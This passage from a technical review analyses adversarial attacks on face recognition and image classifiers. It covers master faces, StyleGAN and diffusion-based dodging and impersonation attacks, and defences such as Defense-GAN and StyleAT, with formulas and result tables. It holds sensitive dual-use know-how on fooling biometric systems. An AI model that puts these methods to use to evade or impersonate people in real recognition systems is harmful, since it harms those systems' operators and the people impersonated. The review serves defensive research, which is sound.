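With $r = 0.4$, this is 12.5% on a circle and 7.5% on an ordinary sphere. It keeps falling in higher dimensions, because the room on the whole sphere grows faster than the room around one point. Terhörst and colleagues computed the capacity and coverage for 3 to 10 dimensions, then extrapolated to 128 and 512 dimensions using an exponential curve for capacity and a cubic one for coverage. They concluded that master faces could be effective only for embeddings with fewer than about ten dimensions.

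Extending the curves from 10 dimensions to 512 is a bold extrapolation. At $r = 1.18$, which corresponded to a false accept rate of 0.001 in Terhörst and colleagues' models, the fitted formula gives a capacity of about $10^{106}$ people. They recommend the formulas only for a general idea of the magnitude.

The assumption of perfect separation is a bigger problem. If every two people were more than $r$ apart, the system would never confuse them and its false accept rate would be zero. A system with a false accept rate of 0.001 doesn't meet this condition, and master faces rely on the crowding that the assumption rules out. So the argument describes a limit that recognition models might approach, but can't show that present ones are safe. Friedlander and colleagues' measurements suggest that models were still some distance from this limit in 2022. For ElasticFace-Arc, the hardest model to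 attack in that test, nine well-chosen points in the embedding space covered 23% of the people in RFW, compared with at most 2.7% by chance.

### A new test in 2026

Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, tested master-face attacks again with recent models and strict thresholds. They chose points in the embedding space that cover as many people as possible, then reconstructed a face from each point. They avoided searching StyleGAN's latent space because they think such a search is likely to miss the best solutions. They fitted some sets of faces to the target's own recognition model and others to a different model, and compared both with random photographs.

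The table shows the share of LFW targets matched by at least one of five faces, at a false accept rate of 0.001.

| Target model | Random photographs | Faces fitted to the target model | Faces fitted to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 0.52% | 2.74% | 1.04% |
| ArcFace | 0.50% | 2.90% | 1.35% |
| AdaFace | 0.47% | 1.43% | 0.88% |
| Amazon's commercial model | 0.49% | 1.37% | 0.43% |

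Faces fitted to the target model did about three to six times as well as random photographs. These rates are for people who were not used in fitting the faces, unlike the nine-face figures for LFW from 2022. The largest advantage in the paper was 9.5 times, at a false accept rate of 0.00001, but the faces matched only 0.076% of targets at that setting, so the figure is based on only a few matches.

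The last column shows that, on the three openly available models, faces fitted to a different model still did about two to three times as well as chance. Terhörst and colleagues' finding that transferred master faces perform like random ones therefore holds for the faces they tested but not for all master faces. On Amazon's model, the transferred faces had no advantage on LFW, but on a second dataset they matched about twice as many people as random photographs did (1.10% compared with 0.56%).

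Even when the attacker knows the model, the match rates are far below those reported for Dlib and FaceNet. At a false accept rate of 0.0001, five fitted faces matched at most 0.44% of LFW targets on any of the four models. Paik and colleagues tested only digital images and did not attack any deployed system, so it is unknown how many of these faces would still match if presented to a camera.

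## StyleGAN compared with diffusion models as the attacker's generator

BigGAN and StyleGAN turn a code into a picture in one pass, while a diffusion model starts from noise and removes it over many steps. Most new attacks of this kind use diffusion models, but they may not be better for every attack. In 2026, Shapira and colleagues compared a StyleGAN attack and a diffusion attack on the same face recognition models and found that each had clear advantages.

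### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model learns from pictures with noise mixed in. If $z_0$ is the original and $\epsilon$ is random noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so the last step is almost pure noise. A network learns to predict the noise in $z_t$. Its prediction $\hat{\epsilon}$ gives an estimate of the clean picture:

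$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

This estimate is poor when there is a lot of noise. To make a new picture, the model therefore removes only a little noise, predicts again and repeats this, often for 20 to 50 steps. The early steps determine what the picture shows, and the later ones add detail.

Stable Diffusion, the public model behind most of the attacks below, works on a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns each 8-by-8 block of pixels into one grid cell containing four numbers. The model removes noise from this grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. A text prompt steers the process through cross-attention layers. Running the denoising steps backwards turns a photograph into a noisy grid from which the model can approximately regenerate it, much as GAN inversion finds a latent code.

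An attack can enter at several points:

- It can change the noisy grid partway through and let the remaining steps finish the picture. The gradient then has to travel back through all those steps, which takes a lot of memory.
- It can push the picture towards a wrong label after each step, using the victim model's gradient, as *ScoreAdv* (2025) does.
- It can leave the grid alone and slightly adjust the weights of the network that predicts the noise.

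### Why newer attacks use diffusion models

Image quality is the usual reason for choosing diffusion models over GANs. *ScoreAdv* describes the image quality of early latent searches with GANs as limited, and *DiffProtect* (Liu, Lau and colleagues, 2023) cites the poor visual quality of existing methods as a reason to try diffusion on faces. *AdvDiff* (2023) reports much higher success and better images than GAN-based attacks, especially on ImageNet.

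Le and Carlsson's earlier tool, StyleAdv, searched StyleGAN's latent space, but their *DiffPrivate* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion. They found that Stable Diffusion reproduced backgrounds, hands and hats better, which matters for photographs that people want to post online. They tested both tools on three hidden face recognition models, with thresholds set to a false accept rate of 0.001. On CelebA-HQ portraits, the models failed to match 87 to 98% of DiffPrivate's faces to their originals, compared with 42 to 76% of StyleAdv's. On portraits from Flickr, they failed to match 92 to 99% of DiffPrivate's faces and 21 to 60% of StyleAdv's. DiffPrivate's pictures were also closer to the originals, at about a third of StyleAdv's perceptual distance.

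These results strongly favor diffusion, but the test was easy in one respect because, like HRFA's face test, it compared each altered face with the photograph it came from. DiffPrivate could also query a separate model up to three times to decide when to stop.

### BoundStyle and DiffPrivate on seven face models

Shapira and colleagues compared DiffPrivate with BoundStyle, their own attack in the latent space of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN. They used both for dodging, which here meant preventing face models from matching each altered face to another photograph of the same person.

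BoundStyle first inverts a photograph to a code $l$ with an encoder, refines the code by optimisation and tunes the generator to that photograph. It then looks for a change $\delta$ to the code that minimises

$$L_{atk} = \mathrm{sim}\big(F(C(G(l + \delta))),\ F(C(x_e))\big)$$

Here $C$ crops and aligns a face, $F$ computes its embedding, $x_e$ is the enrolled photograph and sim is usually cosine similarity. The search starts from a random $\delta$ no longer than a budget $\beta$. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss, each step is

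$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

Dividing by $\|g\|_\infty$, the largest entry of the gradient, makes the number that changes most move by exactly $\alpha$. If $\delta$ is now longer than the budget, a projection shortens it:

$$\delta \leftarrow \beta \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

This attack is PGD applied to the latent code instead of the pixels. In the tests $\alpha$ equalled $\beta$, so every step was at least as long as the largest change allowed. Nearly all of the search therefore probably took place at that limit, with the direction of the change varying from step to step.

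For DiffPrivate, the team capped the change to Stable Diffusion's latent code in the same way, at up to 6. The table shows robust accuracy at the largest budgets, for 216 pairs of photographs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face. The attacker had access to each model's gradients, and the thresholds allowed a false accept rate of 0.01.

| Face model | LFW, BoundStyle | LFW, DiffPrivate | VGG-Face, BoundStyle | VGG-Face, DiffPrivate |
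|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinT | 52.6% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 19.4% |
| LightCNN | 40.5% | 28.7% | 34.0% | 14.8% |
| MobileFace | 50.2% | 38.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% |
| RepVGG | 40.5% | 38.0% | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| ResNet | 39.5% | 33.8% | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| MagFace | 52.2% | 28.7% | 40.8% | 14.8% |
| ArcFace | 45.0% | 31.5% | 34.4% | 14.2% |
| Average | About 46% | About 35.5% | About 37% | About 16% |

Without an attack, every model matched at least 97% of the pairs. DiffPrivate lowered the match rate more than the StyleGAN3 attack did for all seven models on both datasets. But a budget of 3 in StyleGAN3's latent space and a budget of 6 in Stable Diffusion's don't represent the same amount of change, so the table doesn't show which attack is stronger for a given change in appearance.

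DiffPrivate's advantage is even larger when the two methods leave people about equally recognisable. The team's human viewers recognised people about equally often at a BoundStyle budget of 2 and a DiffPrivate budget of 6. At a budget of 2, BoundStyle left average robust accuracy at 74% on LFW and 60% on VGG-Face, compared with 35.5% and 16% for DiffPrivate. An attacker who knows the model and wants the person to stay recognisable would therefore do better with DiffPrivate.

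Some of DiffPrivate's success on VGG-Face may come from imperfect reproduction rather than the attack. At its smallest budget, accuracy barely changed on LFW but fell from 99% to 74% on VGG-Face. Such a small change to the code seems unlikely to cause that large a drop by itself.

### Time and transfer

BoundStyle took an average of 8.3 seconds per image, compared with 79 seconds for DiffPrivate on the same type of graphics processor. A StyleGAN search runs the generator once per iteration, while DiffPrivate runs a series of denoising steps. BoundStyle also needs fewer iterations. At its largest budget, it cut ResNet's accuracy on LFW to 51% after three iterations and 40% after thirty. With DiffPrivate at a budget of 5, ResNet's accuracy was still 98% after ten iterations and took about seventy to fall to 42%.

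In one test, each attack had six seconds per image, and DiffPrivate had no limit on how much it could change the image. ResNet still matched 98.6% of DiffPrivate's faces, compared with 50.9% of BoundStyle's at the largest change allowed. At its usual speed, DiffPrivate could complete only about five iterations in that time, so the test confirms that it is slow but gives little evidence of how well it works when it can finish.

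The 9.5-fold difference in speed also leaves out BoundStyle's preparation time. Inverting the photographs and tuning the generator took about nine days of processor time for a training set of 52,269 pairs, or roughly 15 seconds per pair. Including this time would reduce the advantage to between three and five times, depending on whether the nine days covered one or both photographs in each pair. An attacker who targets the same photograph repeatedly has to prepare it only once.

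BoundStyle's changes carried over better to other models. Shapira and colleagues measured this with a transfer score. Let $S_{ij}$ be the success rate on model $j$ of an attack computed on model $i$. For $N$ models, the score is

$$T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{S_{ij}}{S_{ii}}$$

A score of 1 means the attack works as well on hidden models as on the model used to compute it. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, while DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68.

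The score is a ratio, so it favours attacks that do less well on the model used to compute them. Multiplying it by the average white-box success rate gives a rough estimate of success on hidden models. On LFW the estimate is about 41% for BoundStyle and 28% for DiffPrivate, but on VGG-Face the two are close, at about 54% and 57%.

DiffPrivate also stopped as soon as it had fooled the model it was computed on, which probably hurt its transfer to other models. Without this rule, its score on LFW rose to between 0.53 and 0.61. Those runs used different settings from the main test, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests early stopping accounts for a good part of the gap.

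### Visible changes and faint noise

The two attacks may also transfer differently because they change faces in different ways. A Fourier transform splits the changes made to a face into waves, from broad to fine. Over 90% of the energy in BoundStyle's changes lay within a frequency radius of about 15. The radius was about 30 for DiffPrivate, so more of its changes were fine detail, though that alone doesn't show that the fine detail fooled the models.

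Filters, which remove mainly fine detail, provide a more direct test. The team computed attacks on an undefended ResNet and then filtered the pictures. JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters raised robust accuracy by at most 6 percentage points against BoundStyle, but by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, raised it by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but made BoundStyle slightly more successful. Adding pixel attacks to StyleAT, the team's defensive training method, also helped by up to 9.3 points against DiffPrivate but made almost no difference against BoundStyle.

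To see how BoundStyle alters faces, the team looked for the main directions in its latent changes. The five strongest corresponded to an older appearance, a change in both lighting and nose shape, a younger appearance, a turned head and a different face width. These labels are the team's own interpretation of the five faces that best fitted each direction. Together with the filter results, these directions make it likely that BoundStyle works mainly through visible changes, while DiffPrivate combines visible changes with faint noise.

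This fits Le and Carlsson's aim. They wanted hidden features that would not match what people see in the picture, and they expected the denoising steps to cancel such features unless the attack acted deep inside the process. They also built a second version of DiffPrivate on a diffusion autoencoder, a model with a compact code for a face's main attributes. Small changes to that code visibly alter the face, much as small changes to a style vector do in StyleGAN. The contrast therefore depends more on which code the attack changes than on whether the generator is a GAN or a diffusion model. Stable Diffusion represents a 768 by 768 picture as a grid of 96 × 96 × 4 = 36,864 numbers, each tied to a place in the picture. This leaves far more room for faint local patterns than a style vector of 512 numbers.

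Le and Carlsson found a similar result in their own tests. DiffPrivate kept a higher success rate than StyleAdv after every ordinary filter, but after DiffPure its rate fell to 35%, while StyleAdv's was 60%. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* presents a later face attack that tries to keep diffusion models from cleaning away the attacker's changes.

### Adapting Stable Diffusion to each pair of faces

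DiffPrivate attempts dodging. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *ADV-TGD*, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 for impersonation and changed the model's weights instead of its latent code. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

$$W' = W + \frac{a}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $a$ sets the strength of the change. With a rank of 16, adapting a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix means training 32,768 numbers instead of over a million.

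Adv-TGD trains a new adapter for each pair of attacker and target. It adds a fixed amount of noise to the attacker's photograph, predicts the noise once and computes the estimate $\hat{z}_0$ directly, so the gradient doesn't pass through a long series of steps. A mask limits the change to the face. The main loss reaches zero once every substitute model matches the result to the target with a margin. Other terms push the embedding from the attacker towards the target, penalise remaining similarity to the attacker and keep the face close to a text description of the target. After 65 updates, the method blends the new face into the original photograph.

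Adv-TGD attacked each of four face models using the gradients of the other three. The tests used 1,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with thresholds set at a false accept rate of 0.01. The attack succeeded 85.9% of the time on average, compared with 82.85% for the best earlier method in the comparison, which was also based on diffusion.

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026), by the same team, removed the mask, the text term and the blending, and used 45 updates. The adapter could then change the whole picture, which was meant to avoid visible seams around the face. The reported average was 84.86%. The table shows the results on CelebA-HQ, with the StyleGAN-based *CLIP2Protect* for comparison.

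| Hidden model | Unaltered photographs | *CLIP2Protect* | Adv-TGD | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 2.10% | 46.20% | 90.60% | 89.50% |
| IRSE50 | 5.61% | 78.53% | 94.80% | 93.65% |
| FaceNet | 0.80% | 41.29% | 63.40% | 62.63% |
| MobileFace | 13.60% | 71.43% | 96.20% | 95.03% |

On both datasets and all four models, DiffAttack's success rate is 98.8% of Adv-TGD's, to within rounding. Two different attacks are unlikely to produce such a constant ratio by chance, and the paper doesn't comment on it. DiffAttack's figures can't count as separate evidence until the ratio is explained.

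The thresholds also seem loose for these photographs. At a false accept rate of 0.01, about 1% of unaltered photographs should match the target, but MobileFace matched 13.6%. Each dataset had only five target faces, so the cause could be one or two faces that resemble many people.

A more basic problem is that Adv-TGD may make the attacker look like the target. It adjusts the jawline, eyes and skin to match the target and penalises similarity to the attacker. The paper reports no human judgements on whether the result still looks like the attacker. It reports a structural similarity of 0.981 to the original photograph, but that score includes the background, which the attack leaves almost unchanged. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 28.18 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about ten grey levels over the whole picture (about fifteen for DiffAttack), so the change within the face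 must be larger.

Adapting the model is no faster than searching its latent code. Adv-TGD took 88 seconds per picture on a data-centre processor. The method also succeeded 83.5% of the time on FLUX.1, a newer image generator with a different design, but Ahmadieh and Karimian observed more pixel noise and rougher skin. They also applied it to an ImageNet classifier, but show only example pictures.

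### Diffusion attacks on ImageNet classifiers

An attacker using BigGAN usually starts from a generated picture. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, instead started from 1,000 photographs and used Stable Diffusion 2.0, prompted with the name of the correct class. They also ran the attack on datasets of bird species and car models without training a new generator.

IDATA adds noise to a photograph's grid for 20 of 50 steps, changes the grid and then runs the steps in reverse. Computing the gradient usually requires storing the results of all 20 steps. IDATA uses steps that it can reverse exactly, so it recalculates those results when it needs them. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

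The attack also splits the grid into broad and fine components and changes only the broad ones. Pan and colleagues expected this to improve both transfer and appearance. In their test, it made the pictures look closer to the originals but lowered average success by two to three percentage points.

When IDATA's attack was computed on a ResNet50, ten other classifiers mislabelled 62.7% of the pictures on average. The best earlier diffusion attacks reached 60.9%, and the two pixel attacks reached 40.5% and 48.7%. With three other substitute models in place of the ResNet50, IDATA beat the next best attack by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points. The classifiers mislabelled about 11% of the photographs before any attack, and the success rates seem to include these. The paper measures visual similarity automatically and doesn't report whether people still saw the right class.

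IDATA also shows that a diffusion attack need not depend on faint noise. DiffPure lowered IDATA's success rate on the model used to compute the attack by only 6.8 percentage points, compared with 12.4 to 15.8 points for other diffusion attacks and 39 to 52 points for attacks that changed pixels or colours directly.

### What a GAN still offers

StyleGAN's main advantage is speed, which matters most when an attack needs many images. A master-face search can require generating tens of thousands of faces, and training a face model on attacked images requires new ones for every batch. Shapira and colleagues developed BoundStyle partly because existing attacks were too slow or too weak for such training.

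StyleGAN's latent space is also compact and easy to steer, which let Pérez and colleagues limit an attack to five facial attributes and compare their effects. Stable Diffusion's latent grid has no comparable ready-made directions for steering the image, although a diffusion autoencoder offers something similar for faces. StyleGAN is still the more convenient tool for finding out which visible changes cause errors in a face model.

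These GANs lack variety beyond aligned faces and ImageNet classes. Stable Diffusion can start from almost any photograph and take its subject from a text prompt. For attacks on object classifiers, where the pictures can show anything, that range probably matters more than the extra computing time diffusion needs.

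## Defences against attacks from image generators

Defenders can clean up an image before the model processes it, train the model on attacked images (adversarial training), or control how images enter the system. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems*, call adversarial training the most popular defence, but warn that models trained on some attacks remain vulnerable to others. They describe adversarial attacks mainly as pixel changes too faint for people to see, and many defences assume attacks of this kind. Images found by searching a generator's latent space don't fit that assumption, so a defence that works well against PGD may do little against them.

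### Filters and purification

Filters such as JPEG compression did little against HRFA's bird images or the StyleGAN3 attack BoundStyle. These filters remove fine detail, but both attacks work mainly through visible changes.

Filters do more against DiffPrivate, whose changes seem to include faint noise. Shapira and colleagues used DiffPrivate at the largest budget to attack an undefended face recognition model, RepVGG, and then filtered the pictures. On LFW, the best filter raised robust accuracy from 38.0% to 69.9%. But they had run the attack without taking the filter into account. An attacker could include the filter in the search, as Athalye and Carlini did.

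Purification redraws the whole image with a generator. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, made the BoundStyle attack slightly more effective. Perhaps DiffPure keeps the attack's visible edit, since an older or wider face is still plausible, but loses a little of the person's likeness.

### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a GAN for the same purpose. Their defence applies GAN inversion to every incoming image $x$ and classifies the reproduction instead of the image:

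$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2, \qquad \text{label} = f(G(z^*))$$

The search for $z^*$ takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best result. The defender trains the generator only on unattacked images, so it should reproduce the digit in a picture but not the adversarial noise. The defence works with any classifier and needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that ordinary images lie close to the generator's possible outputs and that adversarial images lie farther away.

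Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce, on the assumption that this removes the adversarial change. That is reasonable for the attacks Samangouei and colleagues tested, all of which changed pixels, but it fails when the attacker searches the generator's latent space. If the attacker submits $x = G(z)$ from the defence's own generator, the closest output is $x$ itself, and a perfect inversion would pass it to the classifier unchanged. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) also notes that adversarial examples from generative models may defeat Defense-GAN for this reason. If the attacker used a different generator, the defence would not reproduce the image exactly, but its closest match might well keep the misleading shape.

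Athalye, Carlini and Wagner confirmed the problem on handwritten digits in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They found generator outputs that looked almost the same as a test digit but got a different label. The defence worked better than it would have with a perfect gradient search, because its search didn't return exactly the image that went in. Their practical attack, which approximated this inversion step, succeeded only 45% of the time.

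The tests covered only small greyscale images of digits and clothing. The work on StyleGAN shows that inverting a large photograph is slower and less exact, so the defence would probably also cause more errors on ordinary images.

### Searching for pairs of latent codes

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) broke Defense-GAN almost completely in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They first asked, more generally, how much an attacker can change the answer of a classifier that sees only generator outputs.

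Suppose every image the defence accepts lies within a distance $\eta$ of some generator output, and the attacker can move an image by at most $\varepsilon$. The original and the attacked image are then at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and inversion moves each of them by at most $\eta$. The two reproductions can therefore be no more than $2\eta + \varepsilon$ apart. Jalal and colleagues searched directly for the worst such pair:

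$$\max_{z, z'} L\big(f(G(z)), f(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \leq 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

Here $L$ measures how much the classifier's outputs for the two images differ. They called this the "overpowered attack" because a real attacker has to start from a given image and can't choose both. If the worst pair got similar outputs, no attack within the limits could do much harm. In practice the search can find bad pairs but can't prove that any of them is the worst, so a failed search doesn't guarantee that the classifier is safe.

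One attack on Defense-GAN searches for a generator output that is close to a real test digit but that the classifier mislabels. The error must also survive small random changes to the image, which stand in for Defense-GAN's inexact inversion. This attack reduced accuracy to 3%, compared with the 55% that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had reached under the same settings, and to 5% under the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also treats the defence as broken.

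As the limit is written in the paper, the total $\ell_2$ distance from the test digit could reach about 4, while Jalal and colleagues allowed only 1.5 or 2.5 when they tested their own defence. The comparison between 55% and 3% is still fair because the limit came from the earlier attack.

### Training on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues proposed training the classifier on the pairs instead of projecting its inputs. They started with a digit classifier trained on PGD images, as Mądry and colleagues had done. They found 50 pairs whose members it labelled differently, adjusted its weights once to bring the answers closer together, and resumed the ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this about ten times. The generator was the decoder of an autoencoder, not a GAN.

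The table shows robust accuracy against PGD with 40 steps. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness.

| Limit on the pixel change ($\ell_2$) | Mądry and colleagues' training | TRADES | Training with latent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

Accuracy in the last column is surprisingly flat. All three networks were trained with a limit of 1.5, and a larger limit gives the attacker more room, so accuracy should fall clearly, as it did for the other two. PGD may have got stuck on the third network, in which case a different attack would lower the figure. More than doubling the number of PGD steps made almost no difference, but extra steps don't help if the gradients are uninformative.

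The test also provides little evidence about unrestricted attacks, because it measured resistance to pixel changes. A smaller experiment on celebrity faces is more relevant. A gender classifier gave the two faces different labels in 57% of the pair search's valid pairs before training and 22% after. The classifier also became less confident about borderline faces, which seems right for pictures with features of both classes.

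The method depends on a good generator. If the generator reproduces real images poorly, $\eta$ has to be large, and the classifier has to give similar outputs for meaningfully different images. Jalal and colleagues also found that too many generated pairs could make the classifier fit the generator's artifacts and end up guessing at random.

### Latent attacks as ordinary mistakes

A simpler approach runs ordinary adversarial training in latent space. For each training image with code $z_i$ and label $y_i$, the attacker looks for the worst small change $\lambda$ to the code, and the classifier learns to label the result correctly:

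$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \leq \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(z_i + \lambda)), y_i\big)$$

Here $\eta$ limits the change to each number in the code. Stutz, Hein and Schiele studied this method in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They made one dataset themselves so that they would know its manifold exactly. It contained the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. The "latent code" was the list of these transformations, and every code gave a genuine letter. For handwritten characters, clothing and celebrity faces, they trained a separate generator for each class, which made it less likely that a change of code would also change the true label.

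Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the classifiers made fewer errors on ordinary test images and latent attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues concluded that errors on the manifold are ordinary generalisation errors, the kind that a classifier makes on any unfamiliar picture, although a latent search finds them faster than chance.

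Latent training is attractive for reasons other than security. Training on pixel attacks usually lowers accuracy, and Stutz and colleagues needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to make up for it. Latent training instead reduced errors on ordinary letters, especially when there were few training images.

The benefit shrank as the generator got worse. It was still clear for handwritten characters but faded for clothing and faces, where many of the attacked pictures looked unrealistic. For characters and clothing, the team recovered the benefit without a generator by training on the worst shifts, rotations and other simple transformations. Defenders who know which changes don't affect an image's label may therefore not need a GAN, though few of the changes StyleGAN makes to a face are as easy to specify.

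### Training on both kinds of attack

In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested latent training on more varied pictures. They trained a StyleGAN on 69,480 photographs from ten ImageNet categories, which were broad enough to sort without distinguishing breeds or species. They then replaced each of these photographs, and each of 7,200 test photographs, with the closest image that the StyleGAN could produce from a style vector, so that every image lay on the generator's manifold.

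On these images they trained several ResNet50 classifiers. Pixel attacks could change each value by up to 4 on a scale of 255, and latent attacks could change each number in the style vector by up to 0.02. Their combined method adds the two worst cases together:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left\{ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i) + \delta), y_i\big) + \max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \leq \eta} L\big(f_\theta(G(w_i + \lambda)), y_i\big) \right\}$$

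The attacks took five steps during training and fifty in the test. The table shows how many test images each classifier labelled correctly.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Latent training did not protect against pixel attacks, and pixel training helped only slightly against latent attacks, although in the BigGAN experiments it had made classifiers more vulnerable to coarse changes. Training on both kept nearly all of the protection against pixel attacks and about three quarters of that against latent ones. It also improved accuracy on unattacked images, in line with what Stutz and colleagues had found.

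Lin and colleagues also tested seven attacks that weren't used in training, including artificial fog, snow and elastic distortion. Combined training beat pixel training against all seven. The largest gain was against fog, where accuracy was 31.78% with combined training and 19.76% with pixel training. On the original photographs, which StyleGAN couldn't reproduce exactly, combined training did better against six of the seven. This result is better evidence than the table that the defence would work in practice, because the photographs a classifier has to label don't normally come from its defender's generator.

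Even so, the best accuracy against latent attacks is only 27.53%, and that is for small changes to a latent code. The attacks also used the same StyleGAN that had supplied the training images. An attacker could use another generator or retrain the same one, and retraining still worked against Dunn and colleagues' repeatedly trained digit classifier. Lin and colleagues report no human judgements, so some of the remaining errors may be on pictures that no longer showed their category.

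### StyleAT for face recognition

Latent training was impractical for face recognition as long as the attacks were slow. At DiffPrivate's speed, the attacks alone would take eight graphics processors roughly 48 days for eight passes through a training set of 52,269 pairs. StyleAT, the training method of Shapira and colleagues, uses a faster attack, BoundStyle.

StyleAT starts from a finished face recognition model and adjusts it with three losses:

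$$L = \lambda_1 L_{clean} + \lambda_2 L_{latent} + \lambda_3 L_{pixel}, \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3 = 1$$

All three are triplet losses, like the one used to train FaceNet. Let $a$ and $p$ be the embeddings of two photographs of one person, and $n$ the embedding of someone else. The loss for this triplet is

$$\max\{0,\ \mathrm{sim}(a, n) - \mathrm{sim}(a, p) + \mu\}$$

where $\mu$ is the margin. The three losses differ in what happens to the first photograph:

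- For the clean loss it stays unaltered, so that the model keeps its accuracy on ordinary faces.
- For the latent loss BoundStyle edits it, so that the model learns to recognise people despite visible changes.
- For the pixel loss PGD adds noise on top of the BoundStyle edit. The team included this because attacks such as DiffPrivate seem to combine the two.

StyleAT chooses as the stranger the face in the current batch that is most similar to the attacked one. It does this because a dodging attack may push a face towards a particular other person, and the model would learn little from a stranger who is easy to tell apart.

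The attacks used in training are deliberately weak. BoundStyle takes three steps instead of thirty, which preserves most of its effect, and PGD takes two. Training each model took about four days on eight graphics processors, not counting the one-time inversion of the photographs.

### How much StyleAT helps

The next table gives robust accuracy when the attacker knows both the model and the defence. DOA, an earlier defence, trains the model on faces with adversarial patches.

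| Model and dataset | Attack (budget) | No defence | DOA | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, LFW | BoundStyle (2) | 70.8% | 69.4% | 84.3% |
| ResNet, LFW | BoundStyle (3) | 39.5% | 35.4% | 50.7% |
| ResNet, LFW | DiffPrivate (6) | 33.8% | 42.6% | 47.2% |
| RepVGG, LFW | BoundStyle (2) | 69.4% | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| RepVGG, LFW | BoundStyle (3) | 40.5% | 34.5% | 54.3% |
| RepVGG, LFW | DiffPrivate (6) | 38.0% | 43.1% | 50.0% |
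| ResNet, VGG-Face | BoundStyle (2) | 59.6% | 55.8% | 65.4% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | BoundStyle (3) | 34.6% | 28.9% | 35.3% |
| ResNet, VGG-Face | DiffPrivate (6) | 17.4% | 16.1% | 18.1% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | BoundStyle (2) | 60.3% | 57.0% | 69.9% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | BoundStyle (3) | 32.0% | 27.6% | 35.7% |
| RepVGG, VGG-Face | DiffPrivate (6) | 17.4% | 21.3% | 20.6% |

On LFW, StyleAT raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points against the strongest BoundStyle attack and by about as much against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training. Accuracy on unattacked faces stayed above 99%. At the more moderate BoundStyle budget of 2, StyleAT cut the share of faces that escaped recognition by about half.

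The results on VGG-Face are much weaker. ResNet gained less than one point against either attack at the largest budget. The dataset had only 156 pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals for StyleAT and the undefended models overlap at every budget, so even the larger gains are uncertain. On LFW, the intervals are clearly separate for BoundStyle budgets of 1.5 and above.

DOA did about as well as StyleAT against DiffPrivate on LFW but usually made models more vulnerable to BoundStyle. Learning to ignore odd patches apparently doesn't help a model against faces that look older or wider. StyleAT's pixel loss likewise helped only against DiffPrivate.

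The largest budget may be too hard a test for any defence. Shapira and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 181 people and asked whether both were the same person. The viewers recognised about 85% of unaltered pairs, 48.2% at a BoundStyle budget of 2 and only 33.2% at a budget of 3. At a budget of 3, the defended ResNet matched half of the LFW faces, a higher share than people recognised, although the people saw a mixture of both datasets. The gains at lower budgets are more useful evidence, because more of those faces still look like the person.

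### When the attacker doesn't know about the defence

StyleAT looks far better if the attacker computes the pictures on the original model and then submits them to the defended one. In this setting, robust accuracy rose by up to 33.3 percentage points against BoundStyle and 50.9 points against DiffPrivate, although the paper's introduction gives lower maximum gains of 28.6 and 46.3 points. The 50.9-point gain was for RepVGG on LFW at DiffPrivate's largest budget, where robust accuracy rose from 38.0% to 88.9%.

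The gains are larger because this is a transfer attack. The search used the original model's gradients, and the retrained model responds differently to the same edits. An attacker who can see the new weights can repeat the search on the retrained model.

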